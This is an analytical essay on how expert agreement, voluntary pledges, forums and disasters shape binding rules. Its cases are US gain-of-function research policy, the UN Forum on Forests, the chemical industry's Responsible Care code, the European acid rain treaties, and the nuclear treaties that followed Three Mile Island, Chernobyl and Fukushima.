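*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, uses "gain-of-function" for work on altered toxins, microbes that can infect new hosts, and microbes that scientists have made more transmissible or harmful. Researchers hope this work will help them predict how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines.

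Geneticists use "gain of function" more broadly, for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Growing a flu virus in eggs to make a vaccine can qualify, because the virus becomes better at infecting egg cells. Almost nobody wants to ban that, so each American rule has had to define which experiments are dangerous enough to restrict, and the definition has kept changing.

| Year | US rule | Experiments covered | Effect |
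|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Funding review | Making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals through the air | Extra review before funding |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air | No new federal money |
| 2017 | Review framework | Enhancing a pathogen that would probably both spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease in people | Extra review before funding |
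| 2024 | Oversight policy | Similar work, including on pathogens that cause only moderate disease | Extra review before funding |
| 2025 | Executive order | Seven kinds of change to any infectious agent or toxin, if the social consequences could be significant | Funding suspended |
| 2026 | Policy on high-risk research | The same seven kinds of change, in agents that harm people, animals or plants | Funding prohibited |

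Political disputes over gain-of-function research can depend on how the term is defined. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told the Senate that NIH had not funded such research in Wuhan. Senator Rand Paul insisted that it had. Fauci relied on the narrow definition of 2017, while Paul used a broader one that covered experiments combining parts of different bat coronaviruses.

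### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two groups that received NIH money made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch human flu and sneeze much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's group introduced three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it had acquired more mutations that let it spread through the air. The ferrets that caught it this way survived. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin put a modified H5 protein onto a human flu virus.

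A US advisory board on biosecurity asked both groups to leave key details out of their papers. In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions, it dropped this request, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Supporters of publishing the details said that health officials could use them to watch for the dangerous mutations in wild birds. Opponents doubted that surveillance was good enough for this, and feared accidents and misuse.

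In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this work that ended up lasting about a year. Like the 1974 halt, it was voluntary and researchers kept to it. But Berg's group had told colleagues that some experiments might be too dangerous to do, while the flu researchers maintained that theirs were safe and important. They paused the work to explain its benefits and give governments time to review their policies.

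Binding rules followed in early 2013. Scientists seeking US funding to work with H5N1 or any of 14 other agents faced new requirements, but some advocates of tighter oversight were still dissatisfied (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*). Researchers outside the United States were already resuming their work.

### Two groups of scientists

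In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its laboratories had mishandled anthrax and accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That July a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. The group proposed a modern version of Asilomar and urged researchers to find safer ways to answer the same questions.

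Other researchers founded Scientists for Science within weeks. They argued that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely, that existing regulations were adequate, and that nobody could learn how microbes cause disease without working on them. They too wanted an open meeting on the subject. Each group collected at least 200 signatures.

Estimates of the risk show how little the two sides shared. In December 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and founding member of the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used American records to estimate that high-containment laboratories had about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that one such infection with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent. The annual risk from one laboratory is then:

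0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 800

Allowing for the number of people a pandemic might kill, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied that these records covered many kinds of laboratories and pathogens. The Rotterdam staff worked with protective suits and sealed cabinets, had been vaccinated and could take antiviral drugs. After adjusting for these precautions, Fouchier estimated that the work would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby found this implausible, since the universe is less than half that old. Their own lowest estimate of the risk was more than three million times higher.

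Fouchier's estimate is much weaker than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. He had a good reason to adjust the average for a well-run laboratory, but multiplying the effects of the safeguards assumes that they fail independently, and a careless or frightened worker can defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures still depended heavily on how easily a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people, which nobody knew.

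### Three years of pause, three projects reviewed

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of flu, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers to pause existing studies voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. NIH also commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which ran to more than a thousand pages. The consultants could compare the risks of different experiments, but they had too little data on human error to estimate the absolute risks reliably.

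The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework. Under the framework, NIH institutes were to refer a proposal to a health department panel if they thought the work was likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects, according to Congress's audit office.

Such a small number could mean that few researchers proposed dangerous experiments, or that the system missed them. Two features of the system support the critics. The institute that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it, and the definition required an expert to predict that a virus would be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid, kills a small share of those it infects, so an experiment on a similar virus might not have qualified. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that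 this is why the biosecurity board's draft proposals would have removed the requirement for a high fatality rate.

### From stricter review to a ban

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that covered more experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The policy nearly satisfied both sides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but objected that the government would tell the public little about the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed much of it.

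The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. According to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its staff, NIH told researchers it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which of the earlier rules still applied in the meantime.

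The White House missed its September deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026.

It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, making it resistant to drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Purely computational work is mostly exempt. The policy works in steps:

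1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal might produce one of the outcomes and states the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes to keep the work outside the ban.
3. A single federal review board, instead of the agency that wants to fund the project, recommends whether it can go ahead.
4. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared free of such risks.

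Violators can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties are stronger than those of 2017, and the board removes the funding agency's conflict of interest. But the researcher still makes the first decision and has to predict what an experiment will produce.

Scientists who had accepted the 2024 policy were less happy with this one. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying its effects could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria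 to find out how a drug works, and the ban's wording on resistance may cover this.

The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organizations would require a new statute. Institutions with federal funding must report relevant work that others pay for, but those without it are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* finds the same gap in a November 2026 rule on synthetic DNA, which requires scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and some that do pay have asked Congress to require screening across the whole market.

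According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, NIH's detailed instructions were still pending and the research it had flagged was still paused.

### Did the experts ever agree?

Gain-of-function research is a poor example of agreement taking the place of action, because the experts agreed on little. Both sides accepted that an escaped pandemic virus would be a disaster, but they disagreed about how likely an escape was, how valuable the experiments were and whether the existing rules were enough. The American government also acted, introducing a funding review in 2013 and a funding pause in 2014.

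The 2017 framework comes closest to a case where agreement took the place of action. Officials could point to it as proof that they were controlling the risk, although it rarely applied. But it does not seem to have done much to reduce pressure for tighter rules, since the government's advisers were recommending a stricter version within five years and the White House adopted one in 2024.

The order of events is evidence against the idea that agreement leads to rules. The two sides came closest to agreeing in 2024, when both cautiously welcomed a policy of stricter review. The outright ban came after a change of president, when the experts were again divided. A funder can act without waiting for experts to agree, but the next administration can reverse its decision just as easily, as happened to the 2024 policy before it took effect.

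### Why biologists settled one dispute and not the other

Both fields were small when researchers agreed to stop. Only a few groups could splice genes in 1974, and the 39 scientists who signed the 2012 halt included the leaders of most of the laboratories that studied how bird flu becomes transmissible. These small numbers help explain why researchers kept to both halts, but not why the disputes ended differently. The size of the field matters more for the later rules, because the 2026 definition covers many people far outside flu research who never thought of their work as gain-of-function.

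Recombinant DNA was much easier to regulate than gain-of-function research because it is defined by a method. Scientists know in advance whether they will be joining pieces of DNA in a test tube, so a committee can check the method against a list. Gain-of-function rules depend on an experiment's result, which may not be known beforehand. For example, some of the mutations that let the Fouchier group's virus travel through the air were not chosen by the group but arose as the virus passed between ferrets.

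Commercial interest also favoured a settlement on recombinant DNA. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976, and two years later the company's scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. Companies wanted stable rules so they could build factories, and they promised to follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily. They also had reason to want those rules relaxed, so their support is not evidence that the risk was small. Gain-of-function experiments that make viruses more transmissible, by contrast, earn almost nobody money. No industry has pressed for a workable rule on them or offered a profitable substitute, as chemical companies did for CFCs, and the scientists who would lose their grants have the strongest interest in the outcome.

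The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function debates differed most in the evidence available. Biologists could give bacteria altered with recombinant DNA to mice and check whether the animals became infected, and within about five years the results had persuaded most of the original critics. For gain-of-function research, no ethical experiment can show how a new flu virus would spread between people, and years without an accident prove little. Ruling out an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, or a thousand years of work at 30 laboratories.

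Past outbreaks have not settled the argument. A flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Critics of gain-of-function research cite it as proof that human error can start a pandemic, while defenders answer that nobody had enhanced the virus and that precautions have improved since. Investigators have not established where Covid came from, and scientists on each side can still interpret its origin in their own favour.

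## How forums and pledges can take the place of rules

Deforestation has not led to a binding world treaty, whereas climate change, nuclear testing and risky biology all led to some binding rules, even if weak or late. Governments negotiated over forests throughout the 1990s and ended up with a permanent United Nations forum for discussion. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, who attended the talks, believes governments designed the forum to achieve nothing.

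### From failed talks to a permanent forum

By 1990 the burning of the Amazon had become a public cause in rich countries, and their leaders called for a forest treaty in time for the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected to outside limits on how they used their land, so the summit adopted only non-binding principles.

Dimitrov described what followed in an interview for the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). Canada and the European Union kept pressing for a treaty, while the United States and Brazil led the opposition. After almost ten years without progress, the American delegation proposed a permanent body for non-binding discussions. The other delegations disliked the idea but eventually accepted it, and the UN set up the Forum on Forests in 2000.

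In Dimitrov's view, the new Forum relieved the pressure on governments. If the talks had collapsed, campaigners would have known that governments had failed and would have kept pushing them. With the Forum in place, governments could answer, "We don't need anything else." They also had somewhere to send later proposals. In 2007 the Forum agreed on voluntary measures, and in 2015 governments extended its work to 2030. If campaigners did ease off, though, the Forum may not have been the reason.

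### Whether the founders meant it to fail

Dimitrov set out the idea of an empty institution in a 2020 article, drawing on his observation of UN negotiations and interviews with participants. Besides the Forum on Forests, he examined the Copenhagen Accord on climate change and the UN Commission on Sustainable Development. The UN created the commission in 1992 to follow up on the promises made in Rio. Its 53 member governments could review progress and make recommendations but could not bind anyone or pay for projects. Another discussion forum replaced the commission in 2013.

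Dimitrov finds that such bodies serve two purposes. They hide the failure of negotiations by letting leaders go home with something that has an impressive name. They also act as decoys, giving governments an excuse to refuse stronger measures.

The Copenhagen Accord fits this account only in part. Dimitrov counted 119 heads of state and government at the conference in December 2009, and says that countries had agreed in advance not to accept binding obligations. The accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to submit their own targets and promised poorer countries about $30 billion over three years. A few governments objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. The accord did little to hide the conference's failure, which newspapers and campaigners reported widely. It also did not stop the talks for long. In 2010 governments adopted much of its content as formal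 UN decisions, and a year later they began the negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement.

Weak results alone don't show that a forum's founders wanted them. UN environmental talks usually require consensus, so any of more than 190 countries can block a text, and the final version may be empty even though nobody planned it that way. Dimitrov gives an example from 2007, when Saudi Arabia objected to a world map of future water supplies in a report by the UN's climate panel. Delegates argued for a day and a half, then left the map out.

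Dimitrov has better evidence for the Forum on Forests. The government that proposed it had also led the opposition to a treaty. Delegates then went through the founding documents word by word and made sure that the Forum could not make forest policy, carry it out or pay for it. Dimitrov watched them do this before anyone could know how the Forum would turn out.

This is good evidence about the United States and Brazil but weaker evidence about Canada and the EU, which had wanted a treaty and may have accepted the Forum to keep the subject under discussion. The founding resolution asked the Forum to consider within five years whether to recommend work on a legal framework, which suggests that not every founder wanted the body to be useless. Outsiders also cannot easily check what Dimitrov saw in closed meetings, and he has belonged to the EU's delegation at climate talks since 2009. Probably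 some founders wanted the Forum as a decoy and the rest accepted it as a poor compromise.

### Talk that makes up for missing action

An organization can substitute talk for action without anyone planning it. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) draws on studies of Swedish local governments, which depend on groups that want incompatible things. A council can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides and a third with what it does.

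In one city, voters wanted many new buildings and the council could afford one. Before an election, the leading politicians listed 44 projects with a school at the top, and promised to build the school as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it second to last. The following month's budget left out both the school and the last-ranked project, even though the council had formally approved that last project before the election. The budget included four other projects, and the city built only one of them, a new town hall.

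Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, but no individual has to be insincere, because different people may make the speeches, set the budget and run the building programme. He also thinks talking in favour of one course makes it easier to take the opposite one, because the talk keeps the support of people who would otherwise object. He suggests this is why a Swedish liberal government carried out the country's largest nationalization of industry. If he is right, a strong public statement about a risk may be a poor sign that action is coming.

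He adds that organizations with divided supporters are drawn to unsolvable problems, since nobody can blame them for failing. They also like to list objectives, compare alternatives and weigh consequences. These procedures let every side state its case, and they produce doubts that make it harder to act.

The Swedish example shows a large gap between promises and results, but it does not show that the promises satisfied anyone or that the council would have built the school if it had talked less. The council had money for only one project, so most of its talk could not have replaced action.

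### Why companies limit themselves

Economists have modelled voluntary limits as a way to prevent stricter laws. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money. Companies can therefore prevent a law by doing less than it would require, as long as they do enough that campaigning for the rest is no longer worthwhile.

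Suppose a law would cut pollution by 100 tonnes, and residents value each tonne cut at 1. If a successful campaign for the law costs them 30, they gain 70. But if companies voluntarily cut 70 tonnes, the law would add only 30, which equals the cost of the campaign. If residents are poorly organized and a campaign costs 80, companies can prevent it by cutting only 20 tonnes.

Nobody loses in this example, because residents get the same net benefit as the law would have given them and companies make smaller cuts. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out the conditions under which this result holds. But the companies in the example have actually reduced their pollution. If they had only promised to, residents might have given up a campaign and got nothing in return.

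The model implies that companies do more when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in American data, which showed that growing membership of conservation groups led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence that pledges reduce pressure for government rules, the step that is hardest to show in the case of forests. Its experiments presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. However, the experiments measured people's responses to researchers' questions about a programme, and a real campaign may have staff and donors who keep it going.

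### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30 per cent in 1980, and most did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

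In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but they decided by how much and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. They assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

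King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using an EPA database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they divided the weight of each release by the smallest spill of that chemical that companies must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

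The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly afterwards. In a second analysis, which looked at whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test could easily have missed an effect. Neither analysis showed that the code helped. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large cuts that the code had not caused.

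Companies chose whether to join, and those that expected the most trouble cutting pollution may have had the most reason to do so. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by predicting whether a company would join from the circumstances of its other factories, such as how much of their pollution was already subject to federal rules. Those circumstances should not directly affect the factory being studied. In the published version, participating companies' factories produced about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable factories of other companies.

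The same two economists found a better result for accidents. In their main estimate, participation made an accident 69 per cent less likely, although another method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

From 2005 members had to let outside auditors certify them. Earlier work by King and Lenox had suggested that this would help, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists outside checks among the features of successful programmes. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*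 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certify a company's management procedures, so a company can be certified without reducing its pollution.

American nuclear power companies have a similar programme that seems to have worked much better. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A federal regulator, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed the programme. The industry body twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

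According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Michael Givel studied confidential industry documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it failed at first. In 1990, a year after the programme began, Congress told the EPA to set binding standards for sources of 189 hazardous air pollutants, many of which came from chemical plants.

In a later episode, a pledge came closer to taking the place of a rule. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a law to make chemical plants less vulnerable to terrorists, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The trade association had added a security code to Responsible Care the month before, and it pointed to its own efforts while lobbying against the bill. The full Senate never voted on it. Companies also objected to the cost, so the bill might have failed without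 the code. Congress authorized binding security rules in 2006, so the code may have helped delay regulation by four years.

### When weak agreements grow

Defenders of forums and pledges reply that many strong treaties started out weak. Their best example, apart from the Vienna Convention on ozone, is the 1979 European agreement on air pollution.

In the 1970s, acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, and much of the sulphur that caused it came from power stations in other countries. Norway and Sweden wanted emissions cut, but Britain and West Germany, two of the largest polluters, refused. The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which more than 30 governments signed in Geneva, required members only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". It set no targets or deadlines for cuts, but it supported a monitoring network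 that measured how much pollution each country sent to its neighbours.

West Germany changed sides in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. Governments then added a series of protocols, including these four:

| Year | Place | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Helsinki | Cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| 1988 | Sofia | Return nitrogen oxide emissions to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
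| 1994 | Oslo | A different sulphur limit for each country, based partly on how much acid its ecosystems and its neighbours' can absorb |
| 1999 | Gothenburg | National ceilings on four pollutants from 2010 |

Britain and the United States stayed out of the 1985 sulphur protocol, but the other countries went ahead with it, and Britain joined the 1994 protocol. Europe's sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1980.

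International lawyers call non-binding agreements soft law, and they call the change to binding rules hardening. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that soft law lets governments agree sooner and learn what a commitment would involve before they make it. Rules on the trade in hazardous chemicals followed this pattern. In 1989 UN agencies started a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. Officials had years of practice with the procedure, so they knew what they were agreeing to when governments made it binding in the 1998 Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004.

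Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack pointed out in 2010 that governments also use soft law to weaken binding rules they dislike. How much the air pollution treaties achieved is also in doubt. In 2005 Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that members of the 1985 protocol had cut sulphur emissions substantially. But countries already inclined to make cuts were more likely to join, and once the researchers allowed for this, the protocol had no detectable effect.

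People who argue that weak agreements grow stronger usually choose examples that did. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, avoided this problem by starting from a list of nearly 700 environmental agreements. They looked for precise, ambitious goals that created no legal duty and found them in 80 treaties, which they sorted into eight groups. The goals could possibly have changed policy in only two groups, European acid rain and ozone. Even there, the goals seem mostly to have encouraged governments that already wanted to act and to have had little effect on those that did not.

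The study tests the effect of goals, but the 1979 convention may have mattered more for its monitoring and regular meetings. The results still weaken the case for expecting a weak agreement to grow stronger, because the two favourite examples are exceptions. An agreement can grow, but this seems to require governments that want stronger rules for other reasons, as West Germany did after 1982.

### What the founding documents can show

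It would be useful to know, when governments create a forum or pledge, whether it will lead to rules or take their place. The most obvious things to check are the body's powers, its funding, how its members make decisions, and whether they have a deadline and a duty to revise the agreement.

| | Forum on Forests, 2000 | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Air pollution convention, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Discuss and recommend | Record national targets | Share research and monitor pollution |
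| Budget | A small secretariat, with no money for forest projects | About $30 billion promised for 2010–12 | Voluntary contributions to monitoring at first |
| Decision rule | Consensus in practice | Consensus, which the conference did not reach | Consensus, but protocols bind only countries that join them |
| Deadline | Review after five years | Targets due by January 2010 | None for cutting pollution |
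| Duty to revise | Consider a legal framework within five years | Assess progress by 2015 | None, though members met every year to review progress |

Judging by deadlines alone, an observer would have expected the air pollution convention, rather than the Forum on Forests, to take the place of rules. The convention set no date for cutting pollution and did not require its members to produce protocols, while the forum had a date for considering a legal framework.

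*Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) argues that governments put off the expensive work of rebuilding an institution until they expect others to do it at the same time. A deadline can still help by creating that expectation. But the Forum's members only had to consider a stronger agreement, so they could meet that duty by considering one and rejecting it. The Paris Agreement goes further by requiring countries to make their plans more ambitious every five years, which is partly why Dimitrov does not regard it as clearly empty. He is not a neutral judge of that clause, because he was on the EU's delegation when the EU fought for it.

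It is also hard to tell from the size of a budget whether governments will act. They promised far more money at Copenhagen than they gave to the air pollution convention in its early years, but what the money pays for matters more than the amount. A few monitoring stations made it possible to trace the sulphur falling on one country's lakes to the countries that emitted it, and the convention's members agreed in 1984 to share the cost of running them.

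The forest and air pollution agreements differed more clearly in their mandates and decision rules. The 1979 convention kept its members informed about each other's pollution, while the Forum's founders removed any power that might have led to policy. The convention also let willing countries adopt a protocol without waiting for Britain or the United States. That rule would have been less useful for forests. Germany and its neighbours could reduce much of their acid rain by cutting their own emissions, but a forest treaty without Brazil would have left out most of the Amazon.

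## What disasters and discoveries add to existing agreement

A shock can push a government to act when expert agreement alone has not, as dying forests did in West Germany over acid rain. But many shocks lead to no new rule, and the results of nuclear accidents have varied. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to changes in American rules but no treaty. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months in 1986, and Fukushima led to a voluntary plan in 2011.

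### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why the US government acts on some problems and ignores others. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe it, Kingdon's theory has three "streams" that usually run separately:

- **Problem:** policymakers are paying serious attention to something.
- **Policy:** specialists have a workable solution.
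- **Politics:** the people who could adopt the solution have the motive and the opportunity.

Major change becomes possible when all three coincide. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity, and most such windows close before anyone uses them.

Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a solution may need years of redrafting before it is affordable and acceptable to specialists and politicians. It therefore usually has to exist before the event, and people may have devised it for another purpose. Its advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for a problem to attach it to. A shock also holds attention better if it confirms an existing worry, so earlier warnings from scientists can matter even when governments ignored them at the time.

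Researchers applied the theory in at least 311 studies between 2000 and 2014. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether anyone can define the streams precisely enough to measure their effects. Once a rule exists, it is easy to conclude that the politics must have been favourable, so a fair test needs evidence of the politics from before the decision.

### Three Mile Island: an American problem

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The federal regulator tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police themselves, and Joseph Rees credited it with making plants safer.

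All three of Kingdon's conditions held in the United States. The public was frightened, the remedies were familiar, and companies feared that another accident could end their industry. Abroad, governments studied the accident and some improved their rules, but no neighbouring country had suffered harm that a treaty might have prevented.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards, had circulated model agreements on emergency help in 1967 and had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants. Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that the proposed system met resistance, apparently because manufacturers and operators considered the information confidential. Western countries began testing a reporting system in 1980, and the IAEA opened it to its own members in 1983, with each country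 choosing which events to report. Fischer adds that the accident greatly spurred the agency's work on emergencies, which proved useful after Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl: two fast, narrow treaties

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected its fallout two days later. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the agency's board asked on 21 May for two international agreements that would take account of its existing guidelines. Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that experts from 62 countries drafted both agreements within five weeks. Governments adopted them on 26 September, which Fischer calls a speed record.

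The experts could start from the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), written by a group that included both Americans and Soviets. It recommended that neighbouring countries report any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The notification treaty repeats that phrase and requires much of the same information. The accident helped turn this recommendation to neighbouring countries into a duty for every member.

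The rules for entry into force also saved time. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect in October 1986, while a 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material from theft needed 21 ratifications and took more than seven years to enter into force.

The text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out what a member must do after an accident that could affect another country:

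1. Notify the countries at risk and the IAEA immediately, stating what happened, when and where.
2. Promptly send the available information on the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and any protective measures.
3. Update that information as the emergency develops.

The treaty covers all reactors, as well as fuel plants and radioactive waste. It does not cover nuclear weapons, so members may choose whether to report accidents involving them. Members can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any country may opt out of this when it joins.

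Under the second treaty, members tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could offer in an emergency. A country that receives a request still decides whether it can help and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

Neither treaty limits how a country designs or runs its reactors, or lets outsiders close a dangerous one. A government could keep operating the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl and still comply fully, as long as it reported any future accident on time. The treaties are legally binding, but they do not count as binding action on reactor safety because they do not restrict the risky activity. The conference that adopted them also declared that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

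Kingdon's conditions therefore held for notification but not for limits on reactors. Everyone had seen the danger of Soviet secrecy, a text was ready, and reporting an accident is a small burden for a government. The IAEA had also published reactor safety codes that governments could write into their own laws, but governments did not want an outside body to enforce them. They took another eight years to agree on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which commits members to general principles and has them review one another's reports.

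Reactors became safer in the meantime without a binding limit. Western governments and international bodies paid for improvements to the surviving Chernobyl-type reactors. A 1996 conference concluded that this work had essentially corrected the design faults behind the accident, though other faults remained.

### Fukushima: a ready solution without support

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. This time governments had an obvious way to strengthen the rules, because they could have made an existing system of voluntary reviews compulsory. Since the early 1980s the IAEA had sent teams of foreign experts to review nuclear plants when governments invited them, and by the end of 1995 the teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries.

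Early drafts of the IAEA's response to Fukushima proposed compulsory outside checks, according to AFP's *UN atomic agency approves safety plan* (2011). By late August the agency was on its third draft and appeared to have gradually weakened its proposals, Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported. The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed compulsory checks. In September all 151 members endorsed a plan that encouraged voluntary visits. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* lists Germany, France, Switzerland and Canada among the countries disappointed by the final version.

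The one condition missing was favourable politics. Reporters described the objections and weaker drafts before the final vote, so this judgement does not depend on hindsight. Little radiation reached other countries, which may have reduced the demand for a treaty, but Germany and Switzerland wanted stricter rules even though the accident had done them no direct harm.

The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, argued that openness would push governments to carry out the voluntary plan (IAEA, 2011). Four years later the agency reported that the plan had made nuclear facilities safer (Kraev, 2015), but this is weak evidence because the agency was judging its own programme. That same year, governments rejected a Swiss proposal to add design requirements to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and issued a non-binding declaration instead.

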